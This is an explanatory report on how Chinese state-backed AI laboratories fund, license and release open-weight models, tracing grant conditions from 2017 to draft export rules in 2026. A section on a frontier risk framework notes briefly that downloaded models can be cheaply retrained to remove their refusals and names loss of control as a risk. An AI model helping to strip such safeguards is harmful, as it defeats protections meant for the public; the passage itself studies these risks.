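# How Chinese state-backed AI laboratories release publicly funded models

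## The laboratories, their funding and their first releases, 2017 to 2022

China's central and local governments fund several research institutes that build large AI models, many of which anyone can download. The best known are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. They opened between 2018 and 2020, soon after the State Council, China's cabinet, adopted a national plan for AI. Each is state-backed, meaning that government founded it or provides most of its money. Private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also give models away, and some receive state support, but they have to satisfy owners and customers.

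A model of this kind is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. A computer adjusts these numbers gradually during training as it processes large amounts of text or images. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A public laboratory that trains a model must therefore decide whether to publish only an account of its work or to release the weights.

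### Founders, money and control

*China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a survey from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the governments of Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen set up Peng Cheng Laboratory in March 2018. The laboratory began as a research centre for network technology and moved into AI later, under its director Gao Wen. Its main asset is Cloud Brain II, a very large computer it developed with Huawei. It counts 59 universities, companies and institutes as "strategic collaborators", and it worked with Baidu on a language model with 260 billion parameters.

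BAAI also dates from 2018 and has the backing of the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government. Its first head, Huang Tiejun, was also vice-dean of Peking University's AI institute. Hannas and colleagues list several other established academics among its leaders, and Zhang Hongjiang, who came from Microsoft's research arm in Asia, on its board. They classify BAAI under brain-inspired research rather than mainstream machine learning, a reminder that large language models were not its obvious purpose when it opened.

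Shanghai AI Laboratory was founded in July 2020 with the support of the Shanghai government. Its founding director, Tang Xiao'ou, had co-founded the computer-vision company SenseTime. The laboratory both spends public money and helps to distribute it. In April 2025, the laboratory and Shanghai's science and technology commission (上海市科学技术委员会) jointly issued a call for basic research on large models, *2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南*. The grants for the first topics listed were small, at 500,000 yuan each for a year's work, and went to organisations in the city.

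These institutes fall between a university and a company. They do not depend on teaching for income, and they can keep engineers and a large computer on one project for months, which a university department can seldom do. Unlike a company, they have no shareholders and little revenue to lose by offering free downloads. In practice the boundaries are blurred, because professors hold posts at both universities and institutes, and companies supply chips and staff. The CSET survey, for example, lists Peng Cheng's best-known early model under Huawei.

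### What a laboratory can release

A model release can have four main parts, and each lets an outsider do something different.

- **The paper** describes the design, the training and the test results. A reader can learn from it and criticise it, but cannot run anything.
- **The weights** let an outsider run the model on their own machines, test it, and train it further for a new purpose. They do not reveal what text the model learned from.
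- **The code** comes in two kinds. Code for running the model is short and makes the weights usable. Training code contains much more of the developers' know-how, because spreading one training run over thousands of chips is hard engineering.
- **The training data** allows others to look for errors, bias, copied test questions or private information, and to train a model of their own.

A model is open-weight if its weights can be downloaded, even if its makers release nothing else. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code, so that others with enough computing power could in principle rebuild it. The licence determines whether users may change the files or sell a product that contains them. Apache-2.0, a standard licence that recurs in Chinese funding documents, allows both.

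In a weaker form of access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and outsiders send it requests through an interface. The developer can change the price or close the service at any time. Chinese officials in the 2010s often meant this kind of access when they wrote about openness.

### "Open source" in the 2017 plan

The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, aiming to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan's four basic principles are technology-led, systems layout, market-dominant, and "Open-Source and Open". In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the last principle is to "advocate the concept of open-source sharing" and to encourage joint innovation between industry, universities and research institutes. The same paragraph promotes converting scientific results between military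 and civilian use, as well as Chinese participation in global AI research. The State Council apparently saw no tension between sharing with the world and sharing with the armed forces.

The passage created little legal obligation, because the State Council did not specify which institutions had to publish or what kinds of output. It could hardly have meant the weights of large language models, which barely existed in July 2017.

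In August 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology published rules for "open innovation platforms", available in English as CSET's *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction*. Companies such as Baidu, Tencent and Megvii ran the platforms, in principle one for each field of application. The ministry wanted the platforms to provide standard test datasets and to share software through open interfaces, model libraries and algorithm packages, above all so that small firms could build on them. It encouraged open-source software, but it expected the companies to raise most of the funding themselves and allowed them to support the platforms by charging for the use of technology. Each operator had to send the ministry an annual report through the provincial authorities. Openness in this sense was a service that large firms offered to smaller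 ones, and they could provide it without releasing any models for download.

### Whether state money carries a duty to publish

Any firmer duty to release models should appear in the grants. The national AI programme funds projects to carry out the 2017 plan. The ministry's project guides list research tasks with "assessment indicators" (考核指标), the results that a project has to deliver. The guides for 2018, 2020, 2021, 2022 and the first batch of 2026 contain 81 tasks, nine of which require some kind of open-source release.

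At first, the programme only encouraged openness. The ministry's application guide for 2018, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南*, "encouraged" open code and shared data in seven tasks on basic theory, and open source in seven more on applied technology. It included no such encouragement for the two tasks on chips.

The 2020 guide, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, was stricter and moved open-sourcing into the assessment indicators for four of its 22 tasks. Two of the four concerned neural networks modelled on the brain, one concerned natural language understanding, and one, open only to project leaders born in 1980 or later, concerned advanced machine learning. For three of them, the indicators listed "data, models and code" as the items to be open-sourced; for the language task, they listed training and test sets, models and basic tools. Three other tasks called for open data or test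 systems but did not mention open source. One of these, on customer-service software, required the winners to give authorised researchers at least a million annotated conversations.

An earlier draft, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, describes an "open-source and open" international system for testing machine cognition, which the final text calls only "open". The officials also replaced an "open sharing platform" for industrial knowledge with a platform for collaboration along the industrial supply chain, and added research on preventing information leaks. They did not change the four open-source indicators. They seem to have been comfortable with open basic research but more careful with industry's own knowledge.

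The 2021 guide, *2021年度项目申报指南* (2021), again sets an open-source indicator for its three theory tasks, on causal reasoning, continual learning and complex systems. It adds a requirement that the released work have "a certain influence" in downloads and registered use. This is the closest the ministry came to measuring whether anybody used the results, but it set no number. A fourth task, on distributed machine learning, requires only open test cases and benchmarks.

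Large models first appear in the 2022 guide, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南*, which the ministry marked as visible only to registered users of its grant system. Task 3.3 offered up to eight one-year projects on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. Teams had to be able to train models of more than 100 billion parameters. They also had to license their "technical schemes or algorithms" under Apache-2.0, version 2 of Mulan (a similarly permissive licence written in China), or a more permissive licence. No other task in the five guides specifies a licence. The clause doesn't cover weights or data, so a team could meet the licence condition by publishing its training code under Apache-2.0 while keeping the trained model private.

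After 2022 the programme was renamed a "national science and technology major project". According to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025), it took applications for the first batch of 2025 projects that November. The programme office's guide for 2026, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, has six tasks, all on AI for science. Its introduction says that the outputs of all six "should strengthen" openness, open source and domestic use. This provision is broader than in any earlier guide but weaker, because none of the tasks sets an indicator for it, specifies a licence or lists files to release. Projects that collect data from major research facilities also normally have to contribute at least a petabyte a year of "private scientific data" to the programme's own platform,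 where it can be used to train scientific models.

| Guide | Tasks | Central funds (million yuan) | Tasks with a firm open-source condition | Applicants' own money per yuan of central funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16 | 870 | 0 (encouraged in 14) | none for theory; 1 for technology; 2 for chips |
| 2020 | 22 | 560 | 4 | none for theory; 1 for chips; 2 for the rest |
| 2021 | 21 | 534 | 4 | none for theory; 2 for most others; 4 for two farming tasks |
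| 2022 | 16 | 472 | 1 | none for theory, most AI for science and one law task; 2 for the rest |
| 2026, first batch | 6 | no total given | 0 (general sentence covers all) | 4 |

One reason for the pattern may be the funding terms in the last column. In 2020 all four open-source tasks were in basic theory, where applicants did not have to contribute their own money. A company that pays two yuan for every yuan from the state has a fair argument for keeping the result. This does not always hold, since the 2022 foundation-model task had both the licence clause and a two-to-one contribution. By 2026 applicants were paying at least four fifths of the matched budget on every task, so the results are hard to describe as simply publicly funded.

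The Ministry of Science and Technology (2021), in the notice that accompanied that year's guide, required every application to cover all the indicators of its task, including any open-source indicator. The 2020 and 2021 guides provide for a mid-term evaluation when two teams work on the same task. In 2022, the foundation-model teams had to take performance tests on a designated platform, and the results counted heavily in the final review and in decisions on further funding. But none of the five guides contains a procedure for confirming that the promised files are online, complete and still there a year later, or a penalty if they are not. Reviewers may well check, but the guides leave that to them.

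Chinese research funders can impose firmer requirements. *关于发布新型油气勘探开发国家科技重大专项2025年度公开项目申报指南的通知* (2025) requires applicants to the national oil and gas programme to sign a pledge to submit and share their scientific data. Local funders also set conditions. In *关于发布2025年度关键技术研发计划“新一代信息技术”项目申报指南的通知* (2025), Shanghai's science commission required one project on faster scientific models to provide an algorithm library that is open-source to the industry. A duty to publish therefore depends on the particular project and does not come automatically with state funding.

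### WuDao and PanGu-α

The first large models from these laboratories appeared in 2021, before any national guide included a task on foundation models. In both cases, the developers published a good deal but did not release the largest model.

BAAI announced WuDao 2.0 in June 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had set the standard a year earlier. That ratio overstates WuDao's advantage because WuDao was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights on each piece of text, whereas GPT-3 uses all of its weights every time. Hannas and colleagues describe the two models as comparable, which is probably more accurate than the tenfold comparison.

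WuDao was a family of models. BAAI did not post the weights of the 1.75-trillion-parameter model that made the headlines, so outside researchers could not test it. They could still build on much of the work. BAAI and its partners at Tsinghua University published smaller related models, including CogView, a 4-billion-parameter model that generates images from text, and versions of the language model GLM with up to 10 billion parameters. The code for FastMoE, the software that made training mixture-of-experts models practical, also became public. Outsiders could get about 200 gigabytes of a text collection that BAAI put at three terabytes. The research papers covered these components separately.

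PanGu-α, from April 2021, is a Chinese language model that Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and Peking University developed together. They trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips in three sizes, with 2.6 billion, 13 billion and 200 billion parameters. Their paper describes all three in detail, including how they split the largest across 2,048 chips. They released code, and weights for the two smaller versions. They did not release the weights for the largest version or the full training corpus, which was 1.1 terabytes of filtered Chinese text.

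The model's size partly explains why its weights were not released. At two bytes per weight, 200 billion parameters take up 400 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of five of the largest Nvidia data-centre chips of the time. Few outsiders could have used the file, though a well-equipped university or a rival company could still have studied the weights. Size does not explain why the training data was withheld.

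Peng Cheng Laboratory put the PanGu-α files on OpenI (启智, Qizhi), a code-sharing community that it hosts. The site works much like GitHub, the American code-hosting service. Teams store code, datasets and weights there, and others copy or improve them. OpenI also offers its users computing time, which helps those whose own machines cannot run the models. The community has written its own open-source licence, but projects can choose a standard one such as Apache-2.0 instead. The site also appeals to a state-backed laboratory because no foreign company can take a release down.

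## Open release becomes normal practice, 2023 to 2025

On 28 February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, BAAI opened FlagOpen, a public collection of algorithms, datasets, software tools and tests for large models. China Daily reported that BAAI wanted it to become the Linux of the field, after the free operating-system core that thousands of programmers, many at rival companies, maintain together. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's head, said the new era needed open source "developed by everyone in the open source community", not open source like Android or under one company's control. FlagOpen had been part of a science ministry project on open-source platforms since 2021, before ChatGPT's launch.

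The comparison with Linux works for software but not for models. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can correct a few lines and send the correction to everyone else. Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code, and two teams that each retrain a copy usually end up with two separate models. But a community can share the tools for training and running models. BAAI later put much of its effort into such tools with FlagOS, software meant to let the same model run on chips from many makers.

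### BAAI's models and data

In June 2023 BAAI released Aquila, a Chinese and English language model with 7 billion parameters. It released the code under Apache-2.0 and the weights under its own licence, which permitted commercial use on conditions BAAI set. It published the training scripts but not the training text. Jiang reported in *China's AI players from Alibaba to state-run institute rush to open source* that BAAI planned a version with 33 billion parameters. BAAI released a 34-billion-parameter model that October as part of Aquila2, and soon afterwards an experimental 70-billion-parameter model under a separate licence. These models were far smaller than WuDao 2.0, but this time BAAI published its largest model as well.

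In August 2023, BAAI released BGE, a family of models for finding text. They turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Search software compares the list for a question with those for stored documents and passes the closest matches to a language model, which can use them to answer. The first BGE models had at most about 330 million parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary computer. BAAI released them under the MIT licence, which sets almost no conditions. It also published the code and a large collection of the paired texts used in training, so outsiders could come closer to rebuilding BGE than any of BAAI's large language models.

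BGE probably also explains BAAI's high download figures. Jiang (2024), in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country's adoption*, put global downloads of BAAI's open models at more than 47 million, against 1.2 million for Meta's Llama 3 on the American model-sharing site Hugging Face. But Llama 3 was only two months old at the time, and small search components such as BGE accumulate downloads quickly because automated systems fetch them repeatedly. The figure is good evidence that developers were building BAAI's work into their products, but it is little help in judging whether BAAI's language models could compete with Meta's.

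BAAI presented Emu3, a model with 8 billion parameters, at the same June 2024 conference and released it that autumn under an Apache-2.0 licence. Emu3 converts images and video into tokens, the units in which a language model reads text, and is trained only to predict the next token. This lets one network both describe and generate images. BAAI published the weights and code for adapting the model, but not the training data or the scripts for the main training run.

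BAAI separately published a collection of Chinese text called Chinese Corpora Internet (CCI), which grew from 104 gigabytes in November 2023 to about a terabyte in September 2024. It consists of filtered pages from websites in mainland China. The collection was useful to developers who lacked Chinese text that met the country's content rules, but it was not the complete training set of any large BAAI model.

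### InternLM and its licences

Shanghai AI Laboratory began much as the PanGu-α team had, by keeping its largest model private and releasing smaller ones. In June 2023 the laboratory and its partners described InternLM, a model with 104 billion parameters. They released a different model with 7 billion parameters in July and a 20-billion version in September.

The laboratory published more of its data than most developers did. In August 2023 it released WanJuan 1.0 under a licence that requires only attribution. The dataset contains over two terabytes of text, captioned images and video used to train InternLM. For WanJuan-CC, the laboratory selected a trillion tokens of English web text and released 100 billion of them. These collections let researchers inspect part of the models' training data, but not reconstruct the whole mixture.

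InternLM was only partly a public product. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) lists SenseTime, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Fudan University beside the laboratory. The developers released second-generation models of up to 20 billion parameters, with weights from several stages of training, so outsiders could study what each stage had changed.

| Release | Parameters | Licence for the weights | Training data | Code |
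|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquila, June 2023 | 7 billion | BAAI's own | withheld | training scripts |
| InternLM, July 2023 | 7 billion, then 20 billion | free for research; commercial users had to apply | partly published | training software |
| BGE, August 2023 | up to about 330 million | MIT | large part published | training code |
| InternLM2, January 2024 | up to 20 billion | same as InternLM | partly published | training software |
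| Emu3, autumn 2024 | 8 billion | Apache-2.0 | withheld | adaptation only |
| InternLM3, January 2025 | 8 billion | Apache-2.0 | withheld | adaptation tools |
| Intern-S1, July 2025 | 241 billion | Apache-2.0 | withheld | tools; training software later |

The licences became simpler, but the training data did not become more open. Companies had to fill in a form to use InternLM2 commercially, though permission was free, and they needed no permission for InternLM3.

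Private developers were also releasing models on more permissive terms. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI and its DigiChina project, compares successive releases from the same companies. Alibaba restricted some of its Qwen2.5 models to research use in 2024, but released Qwen3 under Apache-2.0 in 2025. DeepSeek replaced a licence that limited large-scale commercial use with the MIT licence. The brief attributes part of the shift to competition. A state-backed laboratory would have faced the same pressure, because few users will fill in a form to get a model when they can download a similar one without doing so.

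### What an outsider could rebuild of Intern-S1

Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1, a model for scientific work, in July 2025. It reads text, images, molecular formulas and measurements over time, such as earthquake signals. It has 241 billion parameters and uses 28 billion at a time. *Intern-S1* (Intern-S1 Team, 2025) describes the training in enough detail to tell which parts others could repeat.

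The laboratory started with the 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 language model and added its own image-reading network. It then trained the language model on 5 trillion more tokens of text, over half of them scientific. This stage took about 6.6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, using the common estimate of six per active weight for each token. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly seven times as many. Alibaba gives Qwen3 away, so outsiders can start from the same model, but they cannot rebuild Qwen3 itself because its training data is private.

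The 5 trillion tokens are the largest part that was not released. To collect them, the team had a strong language model label sample web pages by subject, then trained small programs on those labels to sort the rest. This raised the share of relevant text from about 2 per cent to 50 per cent in the subjects the team wanted. The team also extracted text from scientific PDFs, using a slower, more accurate program only for pages full of equations. Another laboratory could apply these methods to public web archives, but it would not have the same documents, some of which came from "archived libraries", or the final selection. The team may have kept the collection private partly because of copyright, though it does not say so.

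The last stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces behaviour that scores well. InternBootcamp, the laboratory's public task generator, supplied more than a thousand kinds of task. The team also used several public question sets, which it names, along with internal mathematics problems, private image collections and anonymised questions from real users. For open-ended conversation, it compared the model's answers with reference answers from a mixture of open and closed models it does not name. An outsider could build something similar but not repeat the run exactly.

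The engineering details are more complete. The team reports when it doubled the amount of text processed per step, which parts of the network it froze, and how closely the final training error matched the forecast. It promised to release the training software in XTuner, the laboratory's public toolkit, and a new version of the toolkit appeared that September.

Intern-S1 is open-weight and well documented, but it is not fully open. An outsider with a large computer could run it, retrain it for a new purpose, or make a comparable science model from the same Alibaba base. The laboratory's own tests suggest how much such a project might gain. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Intern-S1 scored 77.3 per cent, against 71.1 for the Qwen3 model it was built on. On the broader MMLU-Pro test, the gain was only 1.3 points. In this case, a public laboratory depended on a private company's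 free release.

### Instruction, subsidy and encouragement

Chinese officials wrote a great deal about open source in 2025, but national policy mostly encouraged it rather than required it. In its August "AI Plus" opinions, a plan to spread AI through the economy, the State Council (2025) supports open-source communities and calls for projects with international influence. It also encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' course credits and to recognise them as staff achievements. This could matter to researchers who now get credit mainly for papers. But the passage sets no quota or deadline, and because it covers universities, it would affect staff at research institutes mainly through any university posts they also hold.

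Another passage promotes the lawful release of copyrighted content from publicly funded projects. It appears under the heading of data supply, so the State Council probably meant training material rather than model weights.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China presented in Shanghai in July 2025, is addressed to other countries. It promotes cross-border open-source communities and the free movement of non-sensitive technical resources. It does not specify who decides what is sensitive, and it does not require Chinese laboratories to release anything.

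Of that year's local schemes, one from Shanghai's economy and informatization commission came closest to requiring open release. In its July call for AI-for-science projects, the commission told winners to share their data, models and common tools in stages on a city platform, and applicants had to describe in advance what they would share. These terms went beyond encouragement, as did the open-source conditions in some earlier national project guides. But the commission did not specify a licence, and files shared on a city platform may not be available for anyone in the world to download.

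Local governments otherwise relied on money.

| Scheme | What it rewards | Main condition | Most per award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 2025 | AI training datasets | first release to the public, through an approved data platform | 500,000 yuan |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | open-source communities, models and datasets | wide use and influence | 5 million yuan |
| Shanghai, AI for science, July 2025 | research projects | results shared on the city platform | 50 million yuan, up to 70% of investment |
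| Guangdong, August 2025 | open-source communities and service centres | audited running costs | 8 million yuan, up to 30% of costs |
| Shanghai, December 2025 | basic open-source tools | development project | 20 million yuan |

The Beijing Municipal Government's *数据"首开放"奖励申报说明* opens the Beijing award to companies and to "new-type" research institutes, the official category to which BAAI belongs. Half a million yuan would hardly persuade anyone to publish a commercially valuable dataset, but it might pay for cleaning and documenting one that its owner was already willing to release.

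Shanghai's 5-million-yuan open-source award appears in the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), a set of measures to widen the use of AI. They also provide a billion yuan in vouchers for computing, models and training data, so the award was a small part of the package. In a separate call that month, the commission invited applications from general communities with at least 10,000 registered developers, specialised ones with at least 1,000, and models or datasets with at least 10,000 downloads. The commission mentioned no money in the call but was probably using it to find candidates for the award. Applicants had to show documentation and state their licence but did not have to publish training data or code, so an ordinary open-weight model could qualify.

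In Guangdong, the provincial industry department planned to support at most five projects, with up to 40 million yuan in total. The scheme pays for sites where developers share work, rather than funding models. Peng Cheng Laboratory's OpenI is the kind of site the department wanted to support, though the department excluded projects that had already received provincial money.

At the end of the year, Beijing set a target of ten internationally influential open-source projects by 2028, according to Ratopati's *Beijing aims to achieve application of 100 industry-specific large models*. Shanghai set a target of more than 200 high-quality projects and 3 million developers by 2027, according to China Daily's *Shanghai unveils action plan to boost establishment of open source system* (2025). These are goals for city officials, and neither article mentions a penalty for a laboratory that does not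 release its model weights.

### Why release at all

If nobody ordered most of these releases, the laboratories and their funders must have seen some advantage in them, the most practical being domestic adoption. BAAI presented its 2024 tools as a way to make training easier for Chinese institutions and companies. Free weights also let a hospital or a ministry run a model on its own computers without sending its data elsewhere. But the best evidence of adoption concerns DeepSeek, a private company. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a report that at least 72 local governments had started using its models by March 2025.

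Officials also hoped to depend less on American technology. Under Shanghai's December plan, open source should make supply chains more resilient by 2030. The hope has some basis, since many Chinese developers began with Meta's Llama, but by 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory could build on Alibaba's Qwen. Still, both laboratories distribute models through Hugging Face, an American company, and since March 2025 BAAI has been on the US Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology. Open weights can reduce dependence on American models, but they do not supply advanced chips.

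The case for influence abroad is stronger, though most of the evidence again comes from companies. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8 per cent for American developers. Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen3 as the base for its main language model. *Shanghai Unveils Plan for China's First Open-Source Platform Targeting Global Users* (Jin, 2025) describes the city's plan for a platform for overseas developers. Foreign users who download a model do not have to obey its maker, so the influence is weaker than it would be with a service running on Chinese servers.

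Chinese diplomats prefer to speak of a global public good, and the State Council uses nearly the same phrase in the "AI Plus" opinions. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2025) make a theoretical case for the idea. They argue that AI developers depend on one another and have common interests, so each should act as it would want all the others to act, rather than only choosing its best response to rivals. They say open source makes this kind of cooperation possible. Their argument does not explain why a developer should keep sharing if its rivals take the results and publish nothing. Meinhardt and colleagues note that wide use of Chinese models on Chinese infrastructure would also bring business and perhaps political influence.

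The brief concludes that government support contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models but was not the only cause. DeepSeek seems to have had little direct state help, if any, before it became famous. The state helped companies mostly through education, research funding and computing infrastructure. Public laboratories contributed people as well as models, since several researchers from BAAI's WuDao project went on to lead start-ups. But all four model families the brief examines closely come from companies, and BAAI appears only in a list of other developers. State-backed laboratories helped make open release normal in China, but they did not produce the models that foreigners used most.

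Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that, despite its current support, the government could quickly restrict open weights in response to a serious accident or a threat to national security. They point to the crackdown on technology companies that began in late 2020 and to reports of travel restrictions on DeepSeek executives.

### Models that nobody can recall

Shanghai AI Laboratory was studying that danger itself. In July 2025 it published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework covers deliberate misuse, including cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, as well as accidents and loss of control. A "yellow line" threshold gives early warning, and a "red line" threshold marks a risk that the developer should not accept. Below the yellow line, a developer can deploy a model routinely and keep monitoring it.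 Between the lines, it should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. Above the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

The middle zone is the hardest to apply to open-weight models. A company running a model on its own servers can check who uses it, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this. Users can also retrain a model to remove its refusals, often at little cost. "Controlled deployment" of an open-weight model therefore requires most of the control to come before release, including tests on copies deliberately made less safe.

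In an accompanying technical report, the laboratory's researchers applied the thresholds to recent models from several developers. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models were already in the yellow zone. That same month, the laboratory released the weights of Intern-S1, which its makers reported was better than leading closed models at planning how to synthesise molecules.

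## Larger models and the first export rules, 2026

In February 2026, seven months after Intern-S1, Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a successor about four times as large, under an Apache-2.0 licence. It has one trillion parameters and uses about 22 billion of them for each token. In 2021 the PanGu-α team had withheld a model a fifth of that size. Intern-S1-Pro takes up about two terabytes, so few outsiders can run it at full precision on their own machines.

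The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on how much their makers disclose, found no sources for Intern-S1-Pro's training data. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the model was trained on the questions in a scientific test.

The laboratory also released Intern-S2, Atria Dawn and the Sage models. BAAI announced models in June, although its announcements do not always lead to downloads, as WuDao 2.0 showed. It also continued work on FlagOS, its cross-chip software, which Chinese developers increasingly need. In June the delivery company Meituan released a trillion-parameter model that it had trained and run entirely on Chinese computing hardware, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). Its engineers had to make the chips produce repeatable results and use more of the chips' capacity. Public laboratories can spare other developers this work by solving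 such problems in shared software.

On 2 December the Shanghai Innovation Institute, another state-backed institute in the city, announced Nex N3-266B-Base, a base model, meaning one not yet adapted to follow instructions. It has 266 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. The institute promised to release the model's weights, data and evaluation tools. Neither BAAI nor Shanghai AI Laboratory had published the full training data of a language model that large. But the institute did not promise training code, so Nex N3 would still not be fully open.

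### Building on companies' models

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a public laboratory, built Atria Dawn on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The GLM line began five years earlier in the WuDao project, and Z.ai continued it. ZDTaichu5.0, from a family of models that started at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, builds on Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

Building on a company's model saves a laboratory a great deal of work. Alibaba had already done nearly nine tenths of the main training for Intern-S1's language model. But the laboratory cannot make a fully open release, because it never had the company's training data. It also depends on the company continuing to release its best work, and by the summer of 2026 officials were discussing whether companies should keep doing so.

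### The July talks and Xi Jinping's speech

The discussions became public through *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times based on three unnamed sources. Over the previous month, the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended; the story mentions no state-backed laboratory. Officials had not settled the scope, and two sources said the limits might apply only to future models. One source said officials had also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law.

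Two of the sources said Chinese officials worried that Washington might use Mythos, an Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, against Chinese interests. In June the American government had itself ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models. Later in July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the ministry was also consulting companies about training data and chip designs.

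At a roundtable in May, summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, Chinese legal experts had already proposed a system of limits. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models private or inside China. The proposal was not government policy, but it is a useful comparison with the rules that the ministries drafted in October.

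On 17 July, President Xi Jinping called on countries at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a promise that open releases would continue. Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, disagreed. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he points out that openness was only the first of four views Xi put forward. The second concerned awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable, and Xi ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" also dates back to the 2017 plan, so it was hardly a new commitment to publishing weights.

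Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Because it could stop companies from publishing weights, he infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The inference is reasonable but doesn't help much in predicting how officials will treat the next model. They would also have allowed these releases if they were still arguing over a policy, and the July talks suggest that they were.

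Webster then considers what might change officials' minds. A common suggestion is that dissidents could use open models to organise against the Communist Party. He thinks this is unlikely to prompt a change, since anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience has to pass identity checks and surveillance whether or not they use AI. The most capable models can also need hardware worth millions of dollars. He takes cyberattacks on Chinese targets more seriously. A joint American and British government assessment found that recent Chinese models lagged significantly in offensive hacking, which may help explain why officials had not yet acted.

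Webster sets the benefits of openness against these risks. He points out that free models bring goodwill and cloud business, undercut expensive American models, and suit companies that have too few chips to serve many users while training their next model. The benefits had grown by 2026. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a Xinhua story, reported that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. It also reported that the Beijing company Moonshot had released the full Kimi K3 system on 27 July, ten days after Xi's speech.

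### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding AI models to China's export catalogue, a list of technologies that is separate from the country's lists of controlled goods with both civilian and military uses. CSET explains in its translation of the July 2025 edition that the catalogue has two parts. The first contains technologies that nobody may export. The second, which is much longer, contains restricted technologies that exporters may send abroad only under conditions set out in other laws.

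MOFCOM's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), contains a proposal and an order. The proposal would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The AI entries cover large models, agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment, and the additions take effect only when the ministries adopt a final version.

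The order took effect at once, on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register on a MOFCOM website, even if the export had already begun. Exporters must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or pass control of it to a foreign owner. MOFCOM can also require registration in other cases. Exporters must give the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. These requirements suit an ordinary sale better than an open release, which is free and available to anyone.

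Exporters register rather than apply for permission. The ministries describe no review in the notice and set no waiting period. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. According to *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of answers from the Ministry of Commerce's spokesperson, the purpose of registration is to learn what companies want to export and to guard against risks in the meantime.

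The ministries propose to ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. In the same answers, the spokesperson said the final rules would offer an automatic licence or similar relief for open-sourcing AI technology, so that exporters could "basically" go ahead as soon as they file. The rules would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Otherwise, whether they apply would depend on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside.

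| How foreigners get access to a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Requests to servers through an interface, website or app | not a technology export |
| Lightweight version running on the user's own device | not a technology export |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | export; automatic licence possible |
| Other local installation abroad | export; licence required |
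| First publication of the weights | export; automatic licence |
| Weights already public | outside the controls |

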